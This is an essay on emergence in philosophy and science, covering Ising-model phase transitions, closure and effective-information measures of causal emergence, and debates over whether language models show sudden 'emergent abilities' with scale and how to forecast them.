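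Batterman's best evidence comes from behavior very near the critical temperature *T*c. The magnetization there shrinks in proportion to |*t*|^β, where *t* = (*T* − *T*c)/*T*c. A simple theory that ignores fluctuations predicts that β is 1/2, but experiments give about 0.325. Quite different materials share this experimental value, and physicists explain why with the renormalization group, a method for calculating how a system's description changes as one ignores finer and finer detail. Batterman's *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009) argues that singularities are crucial to this kind of explanation. However, *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) applies the renormalization group to large finite systems and argues that it correctly represents their phase transitions as "incipient singularities". Physicists may well need the infinite limit to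 do the calculation, but that need comes from the mathematics they use.

Broken symmetry raises a harder version of the problem, which Fraser explains. With no external field, the average magnetization of a finite Ising magnet is exactly zero, however large the magnet is, because the equilibrium ensemble weights up and down equally. An infinite magnet has two separate equilibrium states, one magnetized up and one magnetized down. The finite magnet's average stays at zero as the magnet grows, so it doesn't approach the magnetization of either state, and a steep curve doesn't solve the problem. Wallace (2018), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Quantum Systems*, calls this a well-known paradox, since physicists define broken symmetry for infinite systems and real ferromagnets are finite.

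Fraser replies that the average doesn't show how the magnet behaves. Below the critical temperature, the probability distribution of the magnetization has two peaks, one on each side of zero, and the magnetization of a large magnet is hardly ever near zero. It stays near one peak for an enormously long time before crossing to the other. The average is zero only over a period far longer than any experiment, or over a large collection of magnets. Similarly, when chemists synthesize Anderson's sugar, they get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules, although each molecule is one or the other.

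Fraser also discusses a second answer, which the mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman developed for quantum systems. Tiny asymmetries, such as a stray magnetic field or a defect in the crystal, may select the direction in which a large magnet points. Borsboom and Dupont, in *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions*, attribute this selection to conditions at the system's edge. These answers can all be right about different magnets. They again make it hard to distinguish emergent constraints from boundary conditions, because something outside the magnet may select its direction while the forces between its spins make that direction last.

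### Whether a magnet is organized

The magnet's magnetization seems to meet Lawhead's definition of an emergent feature. But it isn't obvious that he can count the magnet as emergent, because it resembles his crystals in being regular, low in entropy and not very interesting to watch. If the magnetization does meet the definition, a cooling magnet is organizing itself, since he defines organization as the process by which emergent constraints come to exist. The feedback is internal too, because each spin helps align its neighbors, which help align it in turn.

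The same goes for crystals themselves. When a lake freezes, its molecules stop wandering, the water stops flowing, and people can walk on it. These are changes in the dynamics under very different descriptions. Lawhead defines emergence by how much a feature changes the dynamical form, and a change that removes patterns can be as large as one that adds them. The changes from freezing could therefore be large even if, as Lawhead might object, they leave the ice with fewer interesting patterns than the water had.

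Collier, in *A Dynamical Account of Emergence*, sets a stricter criterion by holding that all emergent objects are dissipative systems, meaning roughly that they give off energy as they operate, as a flame or an animal does. A magnet that just keeps its direction needs no supply of energy, so this criterion would exclude it, even though it is the clearest physical case of a whole with a lasting restriction that none of its parts has when isolated.

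It seems better to distinguish emergence from organization. The magnet has one emergent constraint, while a brain has very many, at different scales, which allow it to respond to different events in different ways. How organized a system is could then depend on how many such constraints it has and how they fit together, so crystals would be only slightly organized. Lawhead would have to give up the claim that every process that produces an emergent constraint is organization, but he could keep nearly everything he says about brains and ant colonies.

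### What counts as a significant change

Lawhead doesn't say how large a change in dynamical form must be to count as significant, or how different two levels must be to count as disparate. Without some standard, the definition covers too many cases. If a pebble jams the gears of a town clock, the atoms in the gears stop circling, the hands stop turning, and people miss their trains. The jam alters the dynamics at several levels, but few people would call it emergent. Blachowicz avoids a similar problem by counting only constraints that make a thing what it is.

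For the magnet, a natural standard for "significantly" is how much longer it takes to cross from one half of its state space to the other than to settle within one half. For a small grid the two times may be similar, and then the direction of magnetization barely constrains anything. For a large grid, crossing takes vastly longer. The ratio of the two times doesn't depend on what anyone knows. This standard is only a partial answer, since it doesn't apply to the jammed clock or to constraints that hold exactly, like the parity of the lamps.

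"Disparate levels" is more of a problem, because Lawhead admits that the choice of a state space for most interesting systems depends partly on what we want to predict and explain. Someone could use this to argue that emergence depends on the observer after all. If a feature is emergent when it makes a difference under several descriptions, and we choose the descriptions, then perhaps we choose which features are emergent.

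The earlier answer meets part of this worry, since we choose whether to count lit lamps but the lamps determine what the count can be. But the definition also requires us to count the levels a feature affects, and that number depends on which descriptions are on the list. The parity constraint shows up if we count the lit lamps but not if we look only at the first lamp. Somebody who wanted it to affect five levels could invent five descriptions that mention the count. To prevent this, Lawhead would need a rule for which descriptions are different enough to count separately, such as requiring each to support its own predictions, but he doesn't give one. Until someone does, calling a constraint emergent is partly a decision about which descriptions to consider, even though it is a fact about the system that the constraint shows up under a given description.

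### The exclusion argument with a constraint in place of a cause

Kim argued that if a physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a distinct higher-level feature has nothing left to cause. To apply this argument to a constraint, suppose that one spin in a magnet with upward magnetization flips down and soon flips back. We can then ask whether the magnetization of the whole magnet caused it to flip back.

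We can work this out exactly in the Ising model. On the square grid, a spin's energy depends only on its four neighbors. If all four point up, pointing down takes 8*J* more energy than pointing up, and at the temperature used above the spin will be down about one time in 200. If two neighbors point up and two point down, the spin is equally likely to be up or down, even if all the remaining spins in a grid of a million point up. Once we know the four neighbors, knowing the magnetization of the whole grid does not improve our prediction of the spin.

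So in this model, only the neighbors and the random effects of heat act on each spin. The magnetization is relevant to a spin only because it makes it likely that the neighbors point up. It is not an additional cause, and Kim's argument explains why no such cause is needed.

Lawhead can reply that he never said the constraint was a cause of that kind. He writes that it makes no sense to ask which bit's state the parity rule caused, and he recommends talking about constraints and systems instead of causes and properties. If the constraint is just the fact that the magnet can't easily reach the other half of its state space, then it isn't a rival to the neighbors as the cause of any flip, and the exclusion argument doesn't apply. But this reply gives up the claim to extra powers.

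Wilson recognizes only two kinds of metaphysical emergence, weak and strong. Lawhead's account posits no new powers, so she would say it can describe only the weak kind. It may not meet her standard even for that, because Lawhead doesn't show that a constraint has the distinctive set of powers Wilson requires.

The concession also brings him closer to Kim than he suggests. He objects to Kim's account partly because it seems to leave emergent features without causal powers of their own, and so without scientific interest. But his constraints have no powers beyond those of the parts either. He can still reasonably dispute that a feature needs extra powers to be of scientific interest. For example, a physicist who wants to know whether a hard disk will keep its data for ten years has to know how long its tiny magnetized regions take to reverse. The forces between neighboring spins determine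 the answer, but knowing those forces for a single spin is not enough, because the time depends on how many spins have to turn over together.

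## Measures of emergence and the choices built into them

Lawhead gives no rule for deciding which descriptions of a system count, but some clearly suit a system better than others. A coarse-graining throws away detail, and we can ask whether it keeps enough to predict the next macrostate from the present one alone. Once someone has chosen a coarse-graining, the answer is the same for everyone.

### Descriptions that predict themselves

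If *f*(*x*) is again the macrostate of microstate *x*, a description is closed when any two microstates *x* and *y* in the same macrostate have the same chance of leading to each macrostate M at the next step:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), then P(M next | *x*) = P(M next | *y*) for every M

(This has nothing to do with the causal closure of physics or with closure of constraints in organisms.)

Four coins lie in a row, and at each step one is chosen at random and turned over. Counting the heads gives a closed description. If three coins show heads, the next count will be two with probability 3/4 and four with probability 1/4, whichever three they are. Recording only whether all four coins match doesn't give a closed description. A row with three heads has a 1/4 chance of matching after the next step, while a row with two heads has no chance. Both rows are in the macrostate "not all matching",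 so that macrostate omits information that affects the probabilities of the next macrostate.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, make this condition the core of their definition of emergence. For a deterministic system, they require that

*f*(*E*(*x*)) = *F*(*f*(*x*))

where *E* moves a microstate forward in time and *F* moves a macrostate forward. In other words, we get the same macrostate whether we run the microscopic law and then coarse-grain, or coarse-grain first and then run the macroscopic law. The Earth's orbit roughly meets this condition, because astronomers can predict it from the position and momentum of the Earth's center of mass and ignore nearly everything else about its particles. Keeping the position and discarding the momentum would ruin the prediction. The coarse-graining must also stay the same over time, since otherwise we could adjust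 it at each step to make any macroscopic law come out true.

Carroll and Parola call the existence of such a description a "highly non-trivial fact about the micro theory", because most ways of discarding information make prediction impossible. They think this is a good reason to call the things it describes real. That seems right, and it doesn't require those things to have new powers, since the microscopic law still determines everything that happens.

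Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed descriptions to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on what each electron in the transistors does. Rosas and colleagues prove that two conditions on a macroscopic description are equivalent: knowing the microscopic history wouldn't improve predictions of the macroscopic future, and every microscopic difference that matters to that future already shows up in the macroscopic history. One of their examples is a gas whose molecules move at random between two connected chambers, which works like the coins. Choosing which molecules start on the left gives no extra control over how many will be there later.

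They also show that the energy of a magnet is closed if swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, as when every spin interacts equally with every other. It isn't closed on the square grid, where only neighbors interact. Two separate down spins in a region of up spins form eight mismatched pairs with their neighbors, and so does a two-by-two block of down spins, so the two arrangements have the same energy. But flipping one of the separate spins lowers the energy, whereas no single flip can lower the energy of the block, so the current energy isn't enough to predict how it will change.

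### Why closure is not enough

Suppose we put all sixteen arrangements of the coins into one macrostate, "some arrangement or other". The next macrostate is certain to be the same one, so the description is closed, but it is useless. Any system can be described this way. A description that tracks only pure noise is also closed. If someone tosses a fifth coin at every step, its present face doesn't help predict its next face, but neither does anything else about the row.

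Rosas and colleagues exclude both cases with a further test. They group macroscopic histories that lead to the same predictions and call a description trivial if all histories fall into the same group. The number of heads isn't a trivial description, because a row with four heads and a row with two lead to different predictions.

The test gives an unexpected result for parity. Rosas and colleagues discuss two rules for updating a ring of cells that are each on or off. Under one rule, the number of lit cells stays odd or stays even, depending on how the ring started, so the parity stores one bit of information. Under the other, the number is always even after the first step, so the parity is trivial. By the same reasoning, the parity of three lamps that flip two at a time is trivial if the lamps always start with an odd number lit. But Lawhead and Bar-Yam treat that restriction as emergent.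 They are looking for a constraint, which rules out some states, whereas Rosas and colleagues are looking for a nontrivial closed description, which needs at least two possibilities with different futures.

Descriptions that have nothing to do with the whole can also pass the test. In the row of four coins, the first coin turns over a quarter of the time whatever the others show, so a description of that coin alone is closed and nontrivial. A description can therefore be closed, or self-contained, without adding anything to a description of the parts.

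### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure what a macroscopic description adds. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a macroscopic description can contain more information about causes than a complete microscopic one. He calls this causal emergence.

His original measure, effective information, comes from an imagined experiment. An experimenter sets the system to each of its *n* states equally often and records what state follows. The effective information is the mutual information between the two:

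EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state the experimenter set)

It is high when each state reliably leads to its own effect, and low when the effects are random or many states lead to the same effect.

A system with four states is a small case of a family that Hoel discusses. States 1, 2 and 3 lead at random to one another or back to themselves, while state 4 stays put:

| Set to | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
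|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the next state is 2 bits. The next state is certain after state 4, but after any other state the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

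States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped into a macrostate A, with state 4 as macrostate B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If an experimenter sets each of them half the time, the effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than at the microscopic level. The gap grows with the number of wandering states. With 999 of them and one fixed state, the microscopic score drops to about 0.011 bits, while the macroscopic score is still 1 bit. Hoel concludes that, for some systems, even a complete microscopic model leaves out part of how causes and effects are connected.

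### Running the same experiment at both levels

The two scores come from different experiments. The microscopic experiment set each state a quarter of the time. The macroscopic one sets A and B half the time each. Because Hoel defines setting A as an average over setting each of its microstates, this sets states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time.

Suppose we use the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 in the microscopic experiment too. The next states then occur with those same probabilities, which gives an entropy of 1.79 bits. The average uncertainty is half of 1.58, or 0.79 bits. The effective information is 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit, and the macroscopic advantage is gone. It also disappears if we match the weights the other way:

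| Weights on states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Microscopic score | Macroscopic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* in 2017, calling the supposed gain "a normalization issue". When the weights match, the macroscopic description can never score higher, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

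Hoel answered in *A primer on causal emergence* (2021) that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Hoel's later work defends equal weights at each scale with the example of a light switch. Someone who tests whether a switch controls a bulb doesn't weight each position by the number of atoms involved. This is a sensible way to test a switch, but it doesn't justify comparing the two scores, since the microscopic experimenter could have used the same weights.

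Hoel's comparison with communication channels is more useful. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any choice of weights on its inputs. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which an experimenter reaches by giving half the weight to state 4. The grouping into A and B shows how to do this, much as a good code shows how to use a noisy phone line. But the capacity belongs to the microscopic system, and no coarse-graining can exceed it.

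Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the groupings that the measure selects. In their three-state example, a system in state 1 or state 3 stays there, while a system in state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. Grouping states 1 and 2 gives the highest effective information, about 0.76 bits, compared with 0.73 for the microscopic description. But an instruction to put the system "in state 1 or 2" is ambiguous, because the chance of reaching state 3 at the next step is zero if the experimenter uses state 1 and 20% if they use state 2.

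Hoel's averaging turns this into 10%. Applying that average at every step gives a 19% chance of reaching state 3 within two steps. The correct figure is still 10%, because state 2 is always empty after the first step. Choosing the grouping by effective information has therefore produced one that isn't closed.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts that scientists can use effective information to judge which description is more useful. But anyone who intervenes on a macrostate also intervenes on the microstates, so he sees no extra causal power at the higher level. When we move up a level, he writes, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system".

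Dewhurst concludes that causal emergence is epistemic, by which he means that it improves explanation or prediction without involving new powers. It isn't epistemic in the narrower sense used so far, because an unlimited observer who used the same grouping and weights would calculate the same score. Dewhurst comes close to this view himself when he compares Hoel's macrostates to Ladyman and Ross's real patterns, whose efficiency is objective.

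### What Hoel changed

Hoel has since acknowledged that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws" in it.

 

He wrote this in *Now published*, a post announcing a new version of the theory. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) sets out the new version in full. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism measures how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and specificity measures the extent to which different states lead to different next states. The score equals the old effective information divided by log₂ *n*, the most information that *n* states could carry.

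In the four-state system, the microscopic description now scores 0.81/2, or 0.41, and the macroscopic one scores 1/1 = 1. With matched weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the scores are 0.5 and 1. The macroscopic description still scores higher with Aaronson's correction, as Hoel says it should. Hoel also discards any grouping that mispredicts the microscopic dynamics, which rules out the bad grouping in the three-state example. A grouping must now satisfy closure, though Hoel stresses that closure doesn't measure what a macroscopic description contributes.

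However, the surviving gain comes entirely from the division. With matched weights, both descriptions carry 1 bit, and the microscopic score is lower only because four states could have carried 2 bits. This does show that the differences between states 1, 2 and 3 don't affect what happens next. It doesn't show that A has any influence that its microstates lack, so it is a poor basis for Hoel's claim that macroscopic scales "contribute additional causal power".

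The new theory also divides credit among several scales instead of assigning it all to one. Hoel follows a path from the microscopic description to the best macroscopic one and credits each step with the amount it adds to the score. In the four-state system, we could first group states 1 and 2, which raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and then add state 3, which raises it to 1. The middle scale gets credit for 0.17. But states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, so nothing in the system favors starting with 1 and 2 over 2 and 3. Hoel lists the reliance on one path as a limitation, and *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the theory to the full set of scales.

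The weights also remain a choice. Hoel and Renzo Comolatti found in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that every measure they studied needs a probability distribution over possible interventions. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) warns that a badly chosen intervention "might reveal more about the probe itself than the system".

In November 2026, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treated Hoel's original measure as a special case of a broader theory in which selecting the coarse-graining is an explicit step. A usable coarse-graining must come close to meeting two conditions: the macroscopic dynamics reproduce the coarse-grained microscopic dynamics, and each macrostate adequately represents the microstates it summarizes. This supports Hoel's decision to discard inconsistent groupings, but it doesn't address whether dividing by log₂ *n* is justified.

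### Information that parts carry only together

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas and another group of colleagues proposed a measure based on synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. They call a feature emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that the individual parts don't.

Suppose three lamps are equally likely to start in any of their eight on-off arrangements. At each step, a mechanism picks at random one of the four arrangements with the same parity as the present one, meaning that the number of lit lamps stays odd or stays even. The present parity therefore gives 1 bit of information about the next arrangement. No single lamp or pair of lamps gives any information about it, so the whole bit is synergistic. Bar-Yam's variety also detects relations of this kind, but among parts at one time.

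The parity in this example predicts its own next value but not the next state of any individual lamp, which Rosas and his coauthors call causal decoupling. They use the term downward causation when a feature of the whole predicts an individual part. For example, a logic gate might turn lamp A on whenever an odd number of lamps were lit a step earlier, while B and C change at random. The current parity then predicts A's next state, which no single lamp does. But the gate only receives a signal from each lamp and switches A. The definition doesn't imply that the whole acts on the part, because it uses causation in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which a cause is something that improves predictions.

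The result depends on what counts as a part. We could describe the same system by the parity and the states of A and B, which together determine C. The parity is then one of the parts, so its ability to predict itself is no longer synergistic.

The measure also depends on which states occur. If the lamps always start with an odd number lit, the parity never varies, so it carries no information and the measure is zero. Hoel objects to measures of this type because, in a ring of elements that each copy their neighbor, the score depends on how varied the starting states are, although the copying works the same way in every case. A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, however, wrote that weighting all states equally suits someone studying a mechanism, but not someone studying what the system actually does.

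Each measure therefore needs some inputs from the analyst before it gives a definite result:

| Measure | What the analyst chooses | What is then a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Microstates, time step, coarse-graining | Whether the present macrostate fixes the chances of the next one |
| Effective information | The same, plus the weights on interventions | The number of bits at each scale |
| Hoel's revised score | The same, plus a path through the scales in the 2025 version | The score at each scale and the gain at each step |
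| Synergy | Parts, time step, feature, distribution of states, and a rule for separating joint from individual information | How much the feature predicts beyond what the parts predict individually |

### Relative to a description, or to what someone knows

These results depend on many choices, but that doesn't show that they are epistemic. Velocity also depends on a choice, that of a frame of reference. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 meter per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. She has no velocity until someone specifies a frame. This isn't due to ignorance, since an observer who knew where every particle was would still have to specify one.

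The same is true of the measures above. An unlimited observer would agree that counting heads gives a closed description of the coins and that recording whether they match doesn't. The observer would also calculate 0.81 bits for the four-state system with equal weights, and 1 bit with the other weights.

Velocity also shows the problem with saying that the macroscopic description is better than the microscopic one. Suppose a sprinter runs down the same train at 8 meters per second. If we measure the walker's speed from the ground and the sprinter's from the train, we get 31 and 8 meters per second. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would wrongly suggest that the walker is faster than the sprinter.

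The analogy is limited because choosing a coarse-graining is less arbitrary than choosing a frame. All steadily moving frames are equally good in physics, but some coarse-grainings are much better than others. Most aren't closed, and the system's dynamics determine which ones are.

The probabilities can still reflect ignorance about the system. States 1, 2 and 3 might seem to follow one another at random only because the description leaves out a variable. If that variable were included, each complete state might lead to exactly one next state, and no two to the same one. The complete description would then get the maximum score on Hoel's revised measure, and no macroscopic description could score higher.

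Hoel accepts that causal emergence would vanish in such a case. He replies that, if all uncertainty were epistemic, this would matter only for a closed model of the entire universe, where nobody outside could intervene and the notion of causation would disappear. But classical mechanics also describes an isolated box of gas this way, with each state leading to one next state and no two states merging, even though an experimenter outside the box could have started the particles differently.

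Even with a hidden variable, the grouping into A and B would still be closed, and the four-state description would keep its score, since leaving out the variable is a choice of description like any other. But the macroscopic description would not contain more causal information than the complete microscopic one. Someone who claimed it did because they didn't know about the hidden variable would be mistaking a gap in their knowledge for a fact about the system.

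## Sudden jumps in what AI models can do

In 2022, AI researchers began using the word "emergent" for abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Researchers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for instance, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

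This definition combines a claim about small models, that they lack an ability, with a claim about a forecasting method, that extrapolating from those models won't predict the ability. An unlimited observer would still agree with the first claim. The second doesn't follow from it, though Wei and colleagues treat it as a consequence. Suppose someone tries longer and longer ladders against a four-meter roof. If they record only whether each ladder reaches the roof, they will see a row of failures and then a sudden success, but if they measure the ladders, they can predict which ones will be long enough.

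The size at which an ability appears also depends on how people build and train models, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. In another case, the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. A much larger PaLM model later passed without the changes they had proposed, which showed that the GPT-3 model had been too small.

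### Getting every digit right

GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known example. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion model managed 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. If an answer counts only when all three digits are right, and errors in different digits are independent, then the accuracy for one digit is the cube root of the accuracy for the whole sum:

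| Parameters | Whole sum right | One digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The table uses 1% for the 6 billion model. Accuracy on whole sums seems to accelerate suddenly, rising by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 19 points per doubling after that. Accuracy on single digits rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and then about 13, so it shows no such acceleration.

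The calculation is rough. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used random numbers from 0 to 999, and about half of the resulting sums have four digits. Assuming four digits gives 32%, 53% and 95%, an even smoother increase. Errors also aren't fully independent, since a mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this reasoning into a general objection. They started from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and usually falls smoothly as models grow. If *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are constants with α negative, the chance of getting one token right is about

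*p* = *e*^(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

If a model gets each token right with independent probability *p*, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability *p*ᴸ. As the model improves, this probability stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), falls much more evenly. The same outputs can therefore show a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on the metric.

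They tested this on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest models were right slightly more often than chance. Earlier tests had too few problems to detect this.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labeled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 45% to 55% changes the second score from 0 to 1 but lowers the squared error only from 0.30 to 0.20. When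 they rescored several LaMDA tasks with a metric based on squared error, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

This is good evidence that a jump in accuracy can happen without a jump in anything inside the model. But "mirage" is too strong for the jump in accuracy itself. Someone who needs correct totals gets them 8% of the time from one GPT-3 model and 80% from the other, regardless of how accuracy on individual digits changed. Choosing a metric is like choosing a coarse-graining, because the score is the same for everyone once the choice is made. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

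### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize the substitute metrics in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute. They point out that an answer of 2724 in place of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, but it weakens the objection less, because the objection needs only some quantity that improves steadily enough to forecast from. They also complain that a logarithmic scale makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look small, but a rise that large can still be predictable.

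A better reply is that some jumps appear under continuous metrics, which give partial credit. The survey cites sharp rises under such metrics in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, phonetic transliteration and French-to-English translation. The translation example is weaker than it looks because one version uses BLEU, a metric that counts short sequences of words that match a reference translation. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU scores can drop sharply after a slight rise in errors.

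Two later experiments avoid that problem. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model learned almost nothing from the biographies until they made up a certain proportion of the text, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that proportion, learning increased sharply, and the change was visible in the loss.

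Gu and colleagues explain their result by limited capacity. A model devotes its capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, so rare facts get almost none until they are common enough, or the model is large enough, that learning them reduces the loss more than other uses of that capacity. The theory also predicts the threshold, because the frequency at which a model starts to learn a fact falls as a power of model size. So a jump can be sharp under a continuous metric and still be predictable. Wei and colleagues' definition makes sharpness and unpredictability easy to confuse.

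Parity tasks suggest one reason why learning can be sudden. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small models to predict 16 bits, each determined by whether an odd number of three particular earlier bits were on. As with the three lamps, knowing two of the relevant bits is no better than knowing none, so learning part of a rule doesn't lower the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped abruptly whenever a model learned the rule for another bit. When the researchers biased a model toward the relevant bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. These jumps happened during training rather than between models of different sizes, but they show that improvement can be abrupt even on a continuous metric.

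A flat score can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, over some range of model sizes, performance fell on hard questions and rose on easy ones. When both trends reversed, the average rose sharply. Jumps can also depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, with two exceptions, the supposed emergent abilities vanished when the prompt contained no worked examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes in the metric, the subset of questions and the prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it.

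### Luck in training

Most plots of ability against size show one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. Training starts from random parameters and uses data in a random order, so a second run could turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

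Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Averaged over many runs, the score rises steadily from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has about a 23% chance of seeing scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, which look like a threshold. It has about a 10% chance of seeing 0%, 90%, 0% and 90%, which would be hard to interpret.

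Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in real language models. In each of 80 runs, they reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs learned to give a valid answer and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned to give valid answers every time. The two groups remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric didn't create the groups.

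This result partly supports both sides. Each run either acquires the skill or fails to, as believers in emergent abilities say, but the chance of acquiring it can change smoothly. Some thresholds remain even so. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs first appeared abruptly when the models had three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Someone who knew every starting parameter could work out how each run would end, but the runs would still fall into two groups.

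Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of variation over time in ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task required repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. Some of the small models never learned to do this, while all the models at the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

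Studies of many models at once can instead hide sudden jumps. Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But if different models acquire a skill at different sizes, their average score will rise gradually even if each acquires it suddenly. A gradual rise in the average is therefore weak evidence against jumps in particular families of models.

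### Predicting an ability before it appears

If "emergent" means that extrapolation fails, then an ability can stop being emergent when someone finds a better way to extrapolate. One such method is to predict abilities from the loss during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain value.

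That pattern doesn't always hold. Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of one model further on Basque, adding some English text for only one. Both became almost equally good at predicting Basque. The copy given English text then gained eight points on a set of tests within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that a simple linear law closely fitted the relation between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

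More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to extrapolate from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier. They could then predict when the ability would appear in models without that training, but only up to about four times the scale of the models they had tested.

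van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use models that score near zero. They made each problem easier by revealing part of a worked solution, and varied how much they revealed. On a test of school mathematics, one family of models stayed near zero until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that computation already scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly both with the amount of help and with the amount of training, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and then set the help to zero.

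The most striking forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with a thousand times more. For this forecast, the help came from another model, which had access to the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the large model's actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

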